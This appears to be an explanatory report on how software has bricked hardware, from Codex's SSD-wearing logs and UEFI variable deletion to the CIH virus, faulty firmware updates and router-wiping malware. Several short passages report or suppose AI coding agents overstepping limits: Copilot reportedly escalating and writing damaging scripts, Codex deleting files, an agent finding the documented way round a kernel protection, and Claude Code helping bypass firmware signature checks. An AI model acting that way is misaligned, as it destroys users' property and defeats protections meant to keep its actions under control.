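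IT之家 found no confirmed case of a destroyed drive and no comment from OpenAI on the new complaints. Rocky's article, last updated on 5 August, still mentions Windows and Mac users who saw constant log writes. Vaughan advises people to install version 0.143.0 or later but gives no measurements from it, and neither do the other sources. The fixes evidently reduced log writes, at least on Fan's machine. It is unclear whether a later version stopped the excess writes everywhere.

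The fixes also can't undo the wear. The owner of a desktop computer can buy another drive and copy the files across. IT之家 points out that the storage chips in recent MacBooks are soldered, so replacing worn-out storage is a much larger repair.

### The program wrote the log, not the model

Codex didn't need administrator rights for any of this. It saved the log in a folder belonging to the person who ran it, and an ordinary user account can write to its own files any number of times.

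The AI model did not choose to write the log either. In the Surface case, by Darcy's account, Copilot wrote the scripts that did the damage. In the Codex case, the damage came from ordinary logging code in the program that runs the model, and a better model would have worn the drive just as fast. Requiring approval for each command would not have helped, because the log was not a command. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the sandbox limits file and network access when Codex runs commands, but the fault was in how much the program wrote to a file it was allowed to use.

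Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of least privilege, as people usually apply it, has the same gap. It limits what a program can reach, but the problem here was how much the program wrote. Even a strict administrator would have given the program access to its log file, because it needs that access to keep a log.

Other software can have this kind of fault too. Zhang and colleagues mention one in the Spotify music app, reported in 2016, that also wrote large amounts of useless data to users' drives. But people leave coding agents running for days, because the agents are supposed to work unattended, whereas they close a music app or at least stop the music.

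### Phones that wore out in days

Zhang and three colleagues, Aviad Zuck, Donald Porter and Dan Tsafrir, had shown years earlier that a program with no special rights could wear out a device completely. In 2017 they began testing whether phone storage lasted as long as usually estimated, using an app that only rewrote its own files. They published more results in 2019 in *Apps Can Quickly Destroy Your Mobile's Flash*.

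They tracked the wear with an indicator that many storage chips provide. It rises from 1 to 11, and each step represents a tenth of the chip's estimated life. At 11, the chip has passed its guaranteed lifetime and may fail at any moment.

| Device | Wear reached | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate 8 GB storage chip | End of estimated life | About 6 days of writing at full speed |
| Separate 16 GB storage chip | End of estimated life | About 7 days |
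| Two BLU budget phones (512 MB and 4 GB) | Phones no longer started | Within two weeks |
| Two Moto E phones (8 GB) | Phones no longer started | Two weeks after the indicator reached 11 |
| Samsung S6 (32 GB) | At least half of estimated life | Not run to the end |
| Samsung S9 (64 GB) | Over 40% of estimated life | Not run to the end |

The papers' claim that every phone could wear out in days or a few weeks is therefore a projection for the two Samsungs, though a reasonable one. The researchers found that the S6 could take at least 88 tebibytes of writes in its lifetime. In a later test their app wrote roughly 70 mebibytes a second, and at that rate 88 tebibytes would take a little over two weeks. (These binary units are 5 to 10% larger than the ordinary ones.)

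The 8-gigabyte chip reached the end of its estimated life after at most about 1,240 complete rewrites, well short of the 3,000 given by the rule of thumb. The S6 came much closer. So although consumer drives in computers often outlast their ratings, it would be unwise to expect that of all flash. Phone makers generally don't publish a rating at all.

A device's lifespan is the total amount of data that can be written to its flash divided by the rate at which software writes it. Phones fare badly because their storage is fast but small. A phone with more storage doesn't necessarily last longer, since manufacturers often add capacity by using denser, less durable cells or by running more chips in parallel, which also raises the write speed. Computer drives have more capacity relative to their speed. At about 20 megabytes a second, the average on Fan's machine, a 1-terabyte drive would take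 most of a year to reach its endurance rating.

Worn-out storage makes a phone unusable because the storage chip is soldered to the main board. Zhang and colleagues write that the repair costs so much that destroying the flash amounts to destroying the phone.

### Why ordinary apps do not do this

If any app can destroy a phone this way, why don't phones fail all the time? For the 2019 paper, the researchers measured how much data about 150 preloaded and popular free apps wrote to storage on a Samsung S6. They ran each app three times for a minute, doing whatever they expected to write the most data, such as recording video at the highest quality, and kept the highest of the three results.

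They calculated that the phone could sustain writes averaging 1.46 mebibytes a second for two years, the length of its warranty. Only ten apps wrote faster than that in use, and none did in the background. The worst was Daily Horoscope, probably because its code was poorly written, since later versions wrote far less. It would have cut the phone's life to less than two years only if someone had used it for seven hours a day. The camera would have needed eight hours a day, and the game Final Fantasy nine. Copying large files from a computer would have needed only a little over an hour a day, but hardly anyone does that daily.

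The reassuring result depends on the assumption that people use their phones for about two hours a day, spread over several apps. The researchers found that Final Fantasy, played at normal rates, would use up 2.5% of the phone's life in two years.

That assumption doesn't hold for a coding agent. Daily Horoscope, the study's most wasteful popular app, was harmless because people closed it. Fan's machine wrote data day and night, and its average rate over three weeks was nearly four times Daily Horoscope's worst.

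### Limits on how much a program may write

In 2017 the researchers doubted that a simple limit on write speed would work, because useful programs often write a lot in short bursts. By 2019 they had designed and tested a limit that allows these bursts.

Their system starts from a target lifespan, such as two years, and spreads the flash's remaining writes over the time left to reach it. Half of that budget becomes a steady rate that all apps share. The other half becomes a daily reserve for bursts, about 62 gibibytes on the S6, and any unused reserve carries over to later days. When a single app uses half of the day's reserve, the phone warns the user and lists the apps that are writing the most. The user can slow the app down or let it continue and accept a shorter lifespan for the phone. Background apps draw on a smaller, hourly share because normal apps write little when nobody is using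 them.

The researchers left the decision to the user because a computer can't reliably distinguish a harmful program's writes from those of a game the owner plays often. Both wear out the phone's storage, and only the owner can judge whether the game is worth the wear.

They built the system into Android on an S6 and tested it in three situations. Recording video would have taken more than an hour to trigger a warning, but the phone's camera stopped by itself after five minutes. A chat app that received a message every five seconds stayed just under the background limit. When they ran their destructive app, the system slowed it to a safe rate within 30 seconds. The monitoring had no measurable effect on the phone's speed. This is good evidence that the idea works, though it comes from only one phone model and a few tests.

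The researchers acknowledge that the design can underestimate the damage done by an app that causes a lot of write amplification. It counts the writes that apps request, because most phones don't report how much the flash physically writes.

The same rules would probably have caught the Codex fault quickly. On a 1-terabyte drive with a 600-terabyte rating and a target life of five years, the daily reserve would be about 164 gigabytes. A program writing at the average rate seen on Fan's machine would use half of that in about an hour and a quarter, so the user would have received a warning on the first day.

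Existing systems do less. The Linux kernel has been able to cap how fast a program writes since version 4.5, but someone has to set the cap, and it doesn't limit the total written over the drive's life. Classmethod describes a case in which macOS flagged Anthropic's Claude Desktop for writing more than about 99 kilobytes a second on average over a day. The MacBook Air in the later Codex report was writing about 35 times as fast, so the flag evidently doesn't stop a program from writing.

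The Codex version that included the first two logging fixes also introduced limits on tokens, the units of text that a model processes and that companies charge for. Codex could now show users how many tokens remained and stop work when none were left. Vaughan's *Beyond Token Budgets* (2026) points out that Codex neither limited disk writes nor displayed them.

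## Laptops disabled by changes to their firmware settings

In 2013, a programmer disabled a Samsung laptop by writing 36 kilobytes to its UEFI variables, the settings in a motherboard's permanent memory. That is far less than the 37 terabytes Codex wrote to Rui Fan's drive without any reported failure. In 2016, the owner of an MSI laptop disabled it by deleting such settings along with his files. The programmer and the MSI owner both used administrator rights.

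### What the settings hold

UEFI firmware has to keep some settings while the power is off, such as which operating system to start first, where to find it, how long to show the boot menu, and which language, screen and keyboard to use. The Linux kernel's source code lists the variables for these settings as standard. Manufacturers also add their own variables, and outsiders often can't tell what those are for.

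An operating system must be able to change some of these settings. When someone installs Linux, the installer adds an entry so that the firmware can find it. Some firmware updates also need to create variables, as Jiao Zhou of Google pointed out in a 2023 exchange with Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer who specialises in firmware. Linux can also save a crash log in the settings memory, which survives a restart and is still available when a crashed kernel may no longer be able to write safely to the drive.

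Garrett, who blogs as mjg59, explains that the variables are usually stored on the same flash chip as the firmware. They therefore remain when the power is off, but the firmware can erase them only in whole blocks.

### The Samsung laptops

In August 2012, the user tadazmas filed a bug report with Ubuntu, a version of Linux, titled *UEFI boot live-usb bricks SAMSUNG 530U3C,np700z5c laptop*. The user had started a Samsung laptop from a USB stick containing Ubuntu. The screen went black, and after a forced shutdown the laptop would not start. The warranty service replaced the motherboard, but the same fault happened again. Ludovico (2012), another owner, confirmed the fault on 24 August, and 66 people eventually marked themselves as affected.

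Starting Linux from a USB stick did not protect these laptops, because the kernel wrote to the motherboard without needing permission from any user account. People start Linux this way to try the system without changing anything on the drive.

Colin Ian King, an Ubuntu developer, had revived other machines with similar symptoms by disconnecting the main battery and the small battery that preserves settings. Samsung owners who tried something similar had no success, which would make sense if the settings were stored in flash memory, since it keeps its contents without power. One owner, who had never used the laptop before, felt he had "just lost 500€". According to bit-tech's *Linux acquitted in Samsung laptop UEFI deaths*, the laptops did not work again until someone rewrote the firmware with factory equipment.

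Ubuntu's developers correctly blamed the firmware but at first thought they could do nothing about it. On 31 January 2013, Brad Figg of Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, posted a patch that stopped Linux's Samsung driver from loading on machines started through UEFI. The driver, which Greg Kroah-Hartman had built with Samsung's help, was the main suspected cause. Owners commenting on Garrett's blog later in 2013 missed the keyboard backlight and fan controls that the driver had provided.

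Garrett then showed that a laptop could be disabled without the driver or Linux. The Register's *Samsung laptops can be NUKED by ANY OS* reported in February 2013 that he wrote a small Windows program that stored 36 kilobytes of data in the UEFI variables. He ran it as an administrator and restarted the laptop, which he wrote "never came back". The data took up well below the 64 kilobytes that should have been available to Windows 8.

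The laptops failed because their settings memory had too little free space. On Linux, the Samsung driver made the firmware try to write to a forbidden area of working memory, and the processor reported a serious hardware error. The kernel then saved a crash log of about 10 kilobytes as UEFI variables, which left the settings memory too full, and the firmware failed at the next start. Garrett's Windows program filled the memory without causing a crash first. The UEFI specification says that a full settings memory should not stop a computer from starting, so the fault was Samsung's. However, any program with enough access could trigger it.

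### Keeping space free

Disabling the driver removed the usual trigger but did not fix the weakness. Garrett therefore changed the kernel to refuse any write that would leave the settings memory more than half full. The Register's *How to survive a UEFI BOOT-OF-DEATH on Samsung laptops* described this limit in March 2013.

The limit was safe, but it caused problems on other machines, and some people could not install a boot loader at all. Suppose the memory holds 64 kilobytes and variables take up 32. The user deletes 16 kilobytes of variables. The firmware only marks them as deleted, because erasing them means rewriting flash, and it still counts all 32 kilobytes as used. Linux then refuses the next write even though a quarter of the memory could be reclaimed. Restarting made the firmware reclaim the space on some machines but not on others.

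Linux developers next tried having the kernel add up the space used by active variables. But the kernel can't read variables that the firmware hides after startup, and it had to estimate how much extra space each variable took. Querying the firmware for the figures earlier, during startup, crashed some systems.

Samsung eventually told the developers that its firmware never needed more than 5 kilobytes free. In June 2013, Garrett replaced the half-full limit with a requirement that 5 kilobytes stay free, and made Linux prompt the firmware to clean up before refusing a write. He said in his message *Modify UEFI anti-bricking code* that he had no Samsung laptop to test the change on. On his blog he was hopeful, but said he couldn't know whether the change would cause problems for other users.

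### The MSI laptop

These changes protected laptops from a full settings memory. They did nothing about missing settings, which caused the next well-known failure.

In January 2016, the owner of an MSI laptop and a friend wanted to remove an Arch Linux installation. Formatting the drive would have been enough, but they thought it would be fun to watch the system delete itself. According to the owner's account, reproduced in The Next Web's *Running a single delete command in Linux can permanently brick some laptops* (2016), they first disconnected every other partition so that the command could reach only that installation. They also had to override the delete program's safeguard against erasing a whole system.

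The laptop did not start again. NDTV quoted the owner as writing that the screen stayed off and the drive light came on for a second. He could not open the firmware settings screen either. He sent the laptop back to the manufacturer under warranty, according to *Remounting efivars as ro to safeguard hardware. Best practice?*, a discussion graysky (2016) started on the Arch Linux forum.

Linux presents UEFI variables as files in a folder. When a program with root access deletes one of these files, the kernel sends the firmware a request to delete the corresponding setting. A command that deletes everything it can reach therefore deletes the settings too. The owner's precaution didn't help because these files appear to be on a drive but aren't.

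Firmware should replace missing settings with defaults. But Peter Jones, a Linux developer, explained in the note to his later kernel change that some laptops used variables to store data that their firmware needed for its startup self-test and could not recreate. By his account, the firmware was still there but lacked the data to finish starting the hardware, although The Next Web reported that it was gone.

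Reinstalling Linux could not restore data missing from the motherboard, and the laptop could not get far enough to read an installation disk anyway.

It is unclear how many models had this weakness. Someone on the Arch forum reported that a friend's ThinkPad Edge had failed in the same way, but did not yet know the exact model. Few owners wanted to test their own machines. Another member pointed out that even a laptop with sound firmware would lose its list of operating systems. A command meant to remove one system could therefore stop the others from starting, although this can be repaired.

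### Who should have prevented it

Much of the argument concerned systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most versions of Linux. Systemd made the settings folder writable at startup. A user asked its developers to make the folder read-only by default. Lennart Poettering, systemd's lead developer, replied that some tools needed to write there. He added that root could already ruin a system by writing directly to the drive, and that "root can do anything really". He then closed the request, according to an account copied to the CentOS mailing list.

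Poettering was right about the tools, but the comparison with the drive is weak, because the MSI owner could not simply reinstall.

In April 2016, linuxrocks123 took up the complaint in the comments on *Ubuntu 16.04 LTS (Xenial Xerus) released*, at the Linux news site LWN. He argued that every layer of software should avoid destroying hardware, so the developers should have fixed both the kernel and systemd. He proposed that systemd make the folder writable only while it changed something. Garrett answered that this would break other programs, including the tool that manages boot entries, which he and others used in automatic installation scripts. The kernel developers had a better fix, which by then they had sent to every supported version of the kernel.

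A small test on the Arch forum supports Garrett. A member made the folder read-only and then installed a boot loader. The installer printed several errors about boot entries it could not change, but finished with the message "No error reported." On a new machine, someone could have believed the installation had worked until the next restart, when the firmware couldn't find the boot loader. Still, linuxrocks123 reasonably replied that a broken script is better than a broken computer.

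Garrett also accepted some of the blame. He had designed the folder and had expected systemd and similar programs to make it writable. An older interface existed, but it could not handle variables larger than about a kilobyte. In a 2016 exchange with flussence, another LWN reader, Garrett said that the developers needed a new interface anyway and that files seemed cleaner. They had no reason at the time to think firmware would be so fragile. In 2024, he wrote in *tmpfiles footgun, apply directly to the forehead* that any blame for the bricked machines was "on me, not systemd". Linux 6.0 removed the older interface, according to a patch that Ard Biesheuvel (2026) accepted into the kernel in July.

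The firmware makers bear the most responsibility, since they stored irreplaceable data where the operating system could delete it. Jones called these faults "100% bugs". But manufacturers have to fix each affected model separately, and owners have to install the update, whereas one kernel change could protect every model.

### Protection by default

Jones made that change in 2016. He wrote in his note that the firmware needs fixing, but meanwhile "it shouldn't be easy to accidentally brick machines". The kernel now marks most variables as protected, and a program that tries to change or delete one gets an error, even when it runs as root. An administrator must remove a variable's protection before changing or deleting it.

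Jones considered it impractical to work out which variables were dangerous and protect only those. Each manufacturer has its own variables, and the only sure test might destroy the machine. He therefore protected everything except a list of variables that the developers believed were safe to delete. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 advice to refuse access by default.

The source code of Linux 6.17 still contains the list of exceptions. It covers the order of operating systems and their entries, firmware drivers, screens and keyboards, language, the boot menu's timeout, requests from the operating system to the firmware, and crash logs. The exception for crash logs makes sense after the Samsung failures, because people need to delete old logs to free space. For most of the others, the kernel also checks that a new value has the right form before passing it to the firmware.

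Saltzer and Schroeder predicted that mistakes in such a system would show up as complaints, and one soon did. In August 2016, an annoyed Arch Linux user asked why he could not remove an unwanted boot entry, even as root. His computer still worked, and Kyle Terrien (2016) pointed him to the recent kernel changes.

The protection is only meant to stop accidents. The Linux kernel documentation page *efivarfs* states that an administrator can still remove a variable after the extra step, which would barely slow someone determined to disable a laptop. Kernel lockdown, which restricts what root can do, is a separate mechanism. The change also doesn't protect computers running Windows or a very old kernel.

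Even legitimate software can automate the deliberate step of removing this protection. A note accompanying fixes for Linux kernel 6.14 describes how fwupd, a common tool for updating firmware, created a variable, removed the protection that the kernel had just applied, and opened the variable again to write to it. According to the note, none of this was really necessary, and fwupd's author was already correcting it. Nobody's computer was at risk.

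Jiao Zhou added an option to Linux 6.7 that lets an administrator give a chosen account write access to the variables without giving it root (Torvalds, 2023). Zhou wanted to run fwupd in a sandbox instead of giving it control of the whole system. Unless an administrator uses the option, only root can write to the variables.

### A coding agent that deletes too much

A coding agent could repeat the MSI owner's mistake. Codex has already deleted some users' files in error, and people ask agents to free disk space or remove old software. An agent working as root might pick a folder too high in the directory tree and delete everything below it, including files that represent firmware settings. Neither Darcy nor Shlegeris reported this happening, although Shlegeris's agent had the necessary access.

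Asking the user to approve the command might not prevent the damage. The prompt would show a command to delete files, and the user would have to know that some of those files represented firmware settings. The MSI owner had thought about what his command would delete and still missed them.

Jones's change works better here because it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the command. On a current kernel, the agent would delete the user's documents and perhaps the whole installation, but the protected settings would remain, so the owner could reinstall the operating system. An agent running under an ordinary user account normally couldn't delete any of the settings, even without the change.

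The protection is weaker against an agent that keeps trying. A person who gets an unexpected refusal may stop and ask about it, as the Arch user did, but an agent might treat it as another error to fix, find the documented way round it and carry on. By Darcy's account, Copilot escalated in this way. That would no longer be the kind of accident Jones had in mind, even though nobody had asked the agent to touch the firmware.

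## The CIH virus and the protection of boot firmware

The CIH virus disabled motherboards by trying to write a single byte to the chip that held their boot firmware. Since a flash chip erases whole blocks at a time, the attempt also wiped the surrounding code, which the PC needed to start. Any infected program could do this, no matter who ran it. Manufacturers protect boot firmware much better today, though in 2026 several disabled customers' machines with their own updates.

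### From a student's computer to 26 April 1999

Chen Ing-hau wrote CIH in 1998 as a student at the Tatung Institute of Technology in Taiwan, and the virus is named after his initials. He told investigators that he had wanted to embarrass antivirus companies and had warned the students he shared it with not to pass it on. By August, there were confirmed infections in nine countries outside Taiwan.

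The virus copied itself into the programs on a computer and spread with them, often in pirated software. Reputable companies spread it too. IBM shipped several thousand Aptiva PCs with CIH on them in March 1999. Yamaha posted an infected firmware update for one of its CD recorders.

An infected computer seemed to work normally until a trigger date. One version activated on the 26th of every month, and in August 1998 it hit about 750 computers in the United States. The most common version activated on 26 April, the anniversary of the Chernobyl nuclear accident, which gave the virus its popular name. Some analysts expected little damage in April 1999 because CIH had already been circulating for months.

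On that day the virus attacked the firmware chip and overwrote the first megabyte of every hard drive with meaningless data. This part of a drive holds the records of where everything else is. Most of the files were still there, and owners could often recover them with software or expert help.

Taiwanese prosecutors couldn't charge Chen in 1999, because the law required a victim's complaint and nobody had filed one. A student complained the following year and the authorities detained Chen again, but he never stood trial. Taiwan added computer crimes to its criminal code in 2003.

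### How much damage it did

Tom's Hardware's *Chernobyl virus turned 27 today, and it could brick your PC* (2026) reports 60 million infected computers and $40 million in commercial damage, without a source for either. The first figure is hard to believe, because the whole United States had about 50 million computers at the time, and the same article says that the virus struck hundreds of thousands of machines on the trigger date. If 60 million computers had been infected, about 98% or more of them must have been cleaned or switched off by then.

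Reports from the time give lower counts of affected computers and a larger loss. South Korea counted 240,000 affected computers, which officials put at about 4% of the country's total. Turkey reported about 300,000. Chinese state media reported more than 100,000, of which only 5% had serious damage. The total is about 640,000, but these are rough official or press estimates, and "affected" evidently did not mean the same thing everywhere.

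The best-founded figure, and the smallest, comes from the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, which confirmed damage to at least 2,328 computers in the United States. Its officials said the true number was probably higher because reporting was voluntary. Press estimates for the country were below 10,000. Many American companies had updated their antivirus software a month earlier because of another virus, Melissa, and found CIH in time.

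Estimates of the worldwide loss exceeded $250 million. That is about $390 for each of 640,000 computers, which is plausible for a repair and some lost work. A total of $40 million would be about $60 each, which seems low. Neither total separates the machines that lost their firmware from those that lost only disk data, so the number of bricked PCs is unknown.

### Why some boards survived

CIH relied on two weaknesses. The first was that Windows 95 and related versions let ordinary programs alter parts of the operating system that should have been protected. The virus used this to gain the same access to the hardware as the kernel. Windows NT kept programs away from those parts, so CIH could not work there. Windows XP brought the NT design to home users in 2001.

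The second weakness was a firmware chip that software could overwrite. On older PCs, changing the firmware had meant taking the chip out. Flash chips, common by the mid-1990s, let owners update it without opening the case. Many boards had a jumper, a small connector that blocked writing until someone moved it by hand. But manufacturers often shipped boards with the protection off to make updates easier, or left out the jumper to save money.

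A board survived if its jumper was in the protective position or if CIH could not write to its chips, since the virus worked only with certain combinations. Neither protected the data on the drives. Owners of the other boards needed a new or rewritten chip, as Kaspersky recalls, and some had to replace the whole motherboard.

The jumper resembled a hardware cut-out, because no program could move it, whatever account the program ran under. But it was inconvenient, because somebody had to open the computer for every update. Later protections were meant to allow the manufacturer's updates and block everything else.

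### Signed updates and recovery copies

In 1998, firmware updates generally included no proof of where they came from. To fix this, the manufacturer adds a digital signature to each update, and the computer checks the signature before installing the update. The check fails if anyone else made the update or changed it after it was signed. The chip also needs write protection, because otherwise a program could bypass the updater and write to the chip directly.

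The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended this combination in 2011 in its guideline SP 800-147. Boot firmware should accept only authenticated updates, and there should be no way to bypass the check. NIST allowed one optional exception, for a person physically present at the machine, as the old jumper had required.

That guideline dealt mainly with keeping bad firmware out. Some manufacturers had already gone further after CIH, by putting a small part of the firmware in memory that software could not rewrite, so that it could restore the rest. NIST took up this idea in 2018 in SP 800-193, which has three aims:

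- **Protection** keeps firmware and its critical data intact, and allows only authorised changes.
- **Detection** means that the device notices when its firmware or data has become corrupt.
- **Recovery** restores them to a sound state, for example from a protected copy.

SP 800-193 also covers critical settings, which can include UEFI variables, and the firmware of other components, such as drives and embedded controllers. If Darcy's account is right, his Surface failed on both protection and recovery. But the guidelines are recommendations, and a manufacturer can sell a computer that does not follow them.

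### Whether modern malware could do the same

The Tom's Hardware headline that CIH could brick a PC "in ways modern malware can't" is wrong as a general statement, and the article contains no argument for it.

In September 2018, the security company ESET reported on LoJax, malware from a hacking group known as Sednit or Fancy Bear. LoJax put spyware into a computer's boot firmware, where it survived reinstalling Windows and replacing the hard drive. To do this, LoJax needed administrator rights and a machine whose firmware was not properly protected against writing. ESET found that the group had succeeded in writing to a computer's firmware at least once. The remedy was to rewrite the firmware with a clean copy or, if that failed, to replace the motherboard.

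LoJax had enough access to ruin the firmware, but it did not brick anything because its makers wanted the computer to keep working. NIST had recommended closing that route seven years earlier. Attackers have also targeted other components. Kaspersky found that the Equation espionage group had put spyware into the firmware of several hard drive models, where formatting the drive could not remove it. Other malware has disabled routers and modems.

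The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more mixed. According to Microsoft, the Surface fault required only administrator rights and a machine with Secure Boot off. In July 2026, the laptop maker Framework released an update that fixed five security flaws, three of which could have let an attacker with high privileges interfere with protected firmware code or its memory. None of the flaw descriptions mentions overwriting the firmware chip. *Framework Laptop 13 AMD Ryzen 7040 Series (Azalea)*, from the open-source firmware project coreboot, lists the chip in the same laptop as not write-protected, but Framework's own firmware may still block writes by other means. *AI enthusiast mods BIOS with Claude Code* (Tyson, 2026) reports that a user got past a laptop's firmware signature checks with the agent's help.

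CIH itself can't infect current versions of Windows, and a successor would normally need an administrator account and a PC model with a gap in its firmware protection. One virus is therefore unlikely to brick PCs of many makes on a single day. But CIH was also limited to certain boards, and it still did serious damage to PCs that used them.

### When the manufacturer's update disables the machine

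Framework, which sells laptops designed for easy repair, emailed owners of one AMD model on 7 July 2026 to recommend the new firmware. It had marked the update as stable and offered it through ordinary installers for Windows and Linux. One owner, whose account appeared on quantum5.ca (2026), waited a month to see whether problems emerged. Framework neither withdrew nor replaced the update, so the owner started it on 5 August and left it running. The screen froze on a garbled picture, and afterwards the laptop would not start.

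Framework's support staff said that the motherboard needed replacing and that the one-year warranty had run out. A new board would have cost at least 500 Canadian dollars, although the owner estimated that the firmware chip sells for about five US dollars. The owner instead bought about $20 worth of equipment, waited eight days for the parts, and used another computer to rewrite the chip while holding a probe against the chip by hand. The writing took less than a minute.

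The laptop started, but it had lost its firmware settings and the boot entry for its operating system, and its serial number had changed to 1234567890. The owner found the boot loader on the drive and reinstalled it. The files on the drive were safe throughout.

Most people who wrote about the update had no trouble. On the forum thread *Framework Laptop 13 Ryzen 7040 BIOS 3.20 Release STABLE*, someone reported that ten machines had updated without a problem before the eleventh locked up and died. In another thread, *PSA*, an owner had updated five boards successfully. Another member of that thread pointed out that forum posts about updates come mostly from people whose updates went wrong.

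Ten successes are weak evidence that an update is safe. If an update bricked one laptop in twenty, a disastrous rate for a manufacturer, ten in a row would still succeed about 60% of the time. Di Benedetto reports in *Framework says it’s addressing a BIOS update* that Framework's founder, Nirav Patel, said a "small percentage" of updates had failed and the company was investigating the cause. When asked for the percentage, the company repeated the phrase. By then it had agreed to replace out-of-warranty boards if it could confirm that a stable update had disabled them.

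Patel also promised a recovery mode for the laptops, which a spokesman said should arrive by the end of the year. Framework had already added it to its desktop computer on 3 August. When the firmware detects that its own code is damaged, it searches the attached drives for a recovery file and rewrites itself. NIST recommended this kind of detection and recovery in 2018, but the idea is older. The owner on quantum5.ca had a 2004 motherboard that could restore itself from a floppy disk, and notes that Dell and HP laptops have recovery features too.

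Recovery modes don't save every machine. A thread soon appeared on Framework's forum about a desktop bricked by the update that introduced the feature. The update possibly failed because the old firmware had no recovery mode to fall back on during the installation.

Other manufacturers had similar failures in 2026. The Next Web's *HP pushed a critical BIOS update through Windows Update* describes expensive HP laptops that would not start after Windows automatically installed updates. Restoring the earlier firmware required a particular HP adapter. Endicott's (2026) *If you own a Lenovo Legion Go, hold off* reports black screens on Lenovo's handheld gaming PCs after an update. Lenovo removed the file, but PCWPlus' *Téglázza a Legion Go kézikonzolt az új BIOS* reports that owners would probably have to pay for the repairs. In the autumn, ASRock replaced a firmware update that had disabled graphics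 cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASRock quietly rolls out new firmware after disastrous previous update*.

Signatures could not have prevented these failures. A signature shows that an update came from the manufacturer, and these updates did.

### What this means for an agent that installs updates

People already ask coding agents to keep their computers up to date. On Linux, the tool that installed Framework's update is an ordinary program that an agent can run with an administrator's approval. An agent could therefore brick a laptop while doing what its user and the manufacturer had recommended. In Darcy's and Shlegeris's cases, by contrast, nobody had recommended what the agents did.

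An agent running on the computer also can't supervise the riskiest part of the update, because it stops when the computer restarts to install the firmware. An agent managing the computer from elsewhere may not be able to tell a slow update from a failed one. Several Framework owners saw a black screen for an alarmingly long time after an update that had worked. Framework warns that interrupting an update can leave a computer unable to start, so an agent that forced a restart because the update seemed slow could cause the failure it was trying to fix.

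An agent could be better than a person at looking for warnings before installing an update. The Framework owner found other people's reports soon after the laptop died, and a search that morning would probably have turned them up. The agent would also have to weigh the small chance that the update would permanently disable the laptop against the security flaws it fixed. At least four of the five flaws could be exploited only by an attacker who already had high privileges or physical access to the machine, so most home users would have done better to wait a few more weeks.

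## Malware that disabled routers, modems and grid equipment

CIH reached one computer at a time, through programs that people ran on it. Routers, modems and industrial controllers are also computers with their own firmware, but an internet provider or a technician usually manages them remotely, through an account on each device or a central system that sends instructions to all of them. Attackers disabled large numbers of devices in four campaigns between 2017 and 2025, and in at least three of those campaigns they used this kind of access.

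### BrickerBot

In March 2017, malware called BrickerBot began trying to permanently disable a decoy device that the security company Radware had put on the internet. Radware's *“BrickerBot” Results In Permanent Denial-of-Service* (2017) counted 1,895 attempts in four days. The malware logged in to cameras, routers and other small devices using factory passwords that the owners had never changed. The accounts it logged in to could change anything on the device, and BrickerBot used them to overwrite the device's storage, including the flash memory that normally holds the firmware.

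The number of attempts on a decoy is weak evidence of how many real devices BrickerBot destroyed. The only overall count comes from someone calling himself Janit0r, who said he wrote the malware. According to Silicon UK, he claimed about 200,000 devices by January 2017 and more than 2 million by late April. By December, when he announced his retirement, he claimed 10 million. Such claims are hard to check remotely because a bricked camera looks much like an unplugged one. Radware could not verify the April figure, and Justin Shattuck of the security company F5 wrote that without more data researchers could only speculate.

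Janit0r said he wanted to protect the internet from Mirai, malware that took over insecure devices and used them to flood websites with traffic. BrickerBot supposedly tried to secure each device first and destroyed it only as a "plan B". Shattuck pointed out that the owner of a destroyed device might buy another just as insecure.

Local outages give a better idea of the scale, though BrickerBot's role in them is uncertain. In April 2017, thousands of customers of Sierra Tel, a small Californian provider, lost their connections when malware attacked one model of modem. Janit0r said BrickerBot had been active on the network, but that other malware had just infected the same modems. In July, an attack hit modems belonging to customers of the Indian state operator BSNL. The military think tank CLAWS put the number at 60,000, but domain-b's *BSNL asks internet users to change password after malware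 attack* (2017) gives BSNL's own figure of nearly 2,000. Janit0r's total would require many outages of this size.

### Satellite modems on the day of an invasion

On 24 February 2022, at almost the same time as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe lost their connection to the KA-SAT network. *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), by Viasat, the American company that owned the service, explains that the attackers got in through a misconfigured remote-access device. They then reached the part of the network that staff used to manage the modems, and sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to many home modems at once. The commands overwrote flash-memory data that the modems needed to go online. Many of the modems outside Ukraine went offline within about 45 minutes.

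Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen, researchers at the security company SentinelOne, doubted in *AcidRain* that legitimate commands could do so much harm. They had found a program that wiped modems and routers, which they named AcidRain, and they suggested that the attackers had used Viasat's management system to deliver it. Viasat then confirmed that this program had run on the modems and that a legitimate management command had started it.

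Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had used its normal update process, so a signature check on updates, like those manufacturers adopted after CIH, might have made no difference.

The attack also cut off 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe from their manufacturer, Enercon, which monitored them by satellite. Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online* reports Enercon's statement that it and its customers were not the direct target. The turbines kept generating in automatic mode, and grid operators could still limit their output. But Enercon couldn't detect faults remotely and had to ask the owners to report them. Many of the wind farms had no second communication link. By 19 April, almost eight weeks after the attack, Enercon had reconnected just over 95% of the turbines.

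### The routers of one American provider

Between 25 and 27 October 2023, routers belonging to customers of a single American internet provider stopped working and showed a steady red light. Black Lotus Labs, the security research team of the telecommunications company Lumen, published the first detailed account seven months later. *The Pumpkin Eclipse* (2024) does not name the provider, but heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of routers of a US provider destroyed* identifies it as Windstream, which serves mainly rural areas in 18 states.

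Most reports give the loss as 600,000 routers. That number came from internet scans, in which about half of the provider's devices disappeared within days. A week after publication, Black Lotus Labs revised its report to say it believed the attack had mainly hit ActionTec routers, and that other makes might have disappeared from the scans because the provider was trying to contain the damage. The report now gives the loss as "hundreds of thousands" of routers. The scans showed a drop of about 179,000 addresses with ActionTec equipment, which is probably a better estimate than 600,000.

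The revision may also explain why the scans showed some 360,000 additional devices of other makes in the same three days. At the time, heise online wondered how Windstream could have connected so many new routers so fast. Existing routers may instead have begun to respond differently to the scans.

The cause is less certain than in the Viasat case. Black Lotus Labs never learned how the attackers got in and never recovered the program that did the damage. Because the routers had to be replaced, it inferred that the attackers had corrupted their firmware. It also found that routers on the network had communicated with servers distributing a known kind of remote-control malware. Someone had apparently built one of the malware's files on 25 October, the day the failures began.

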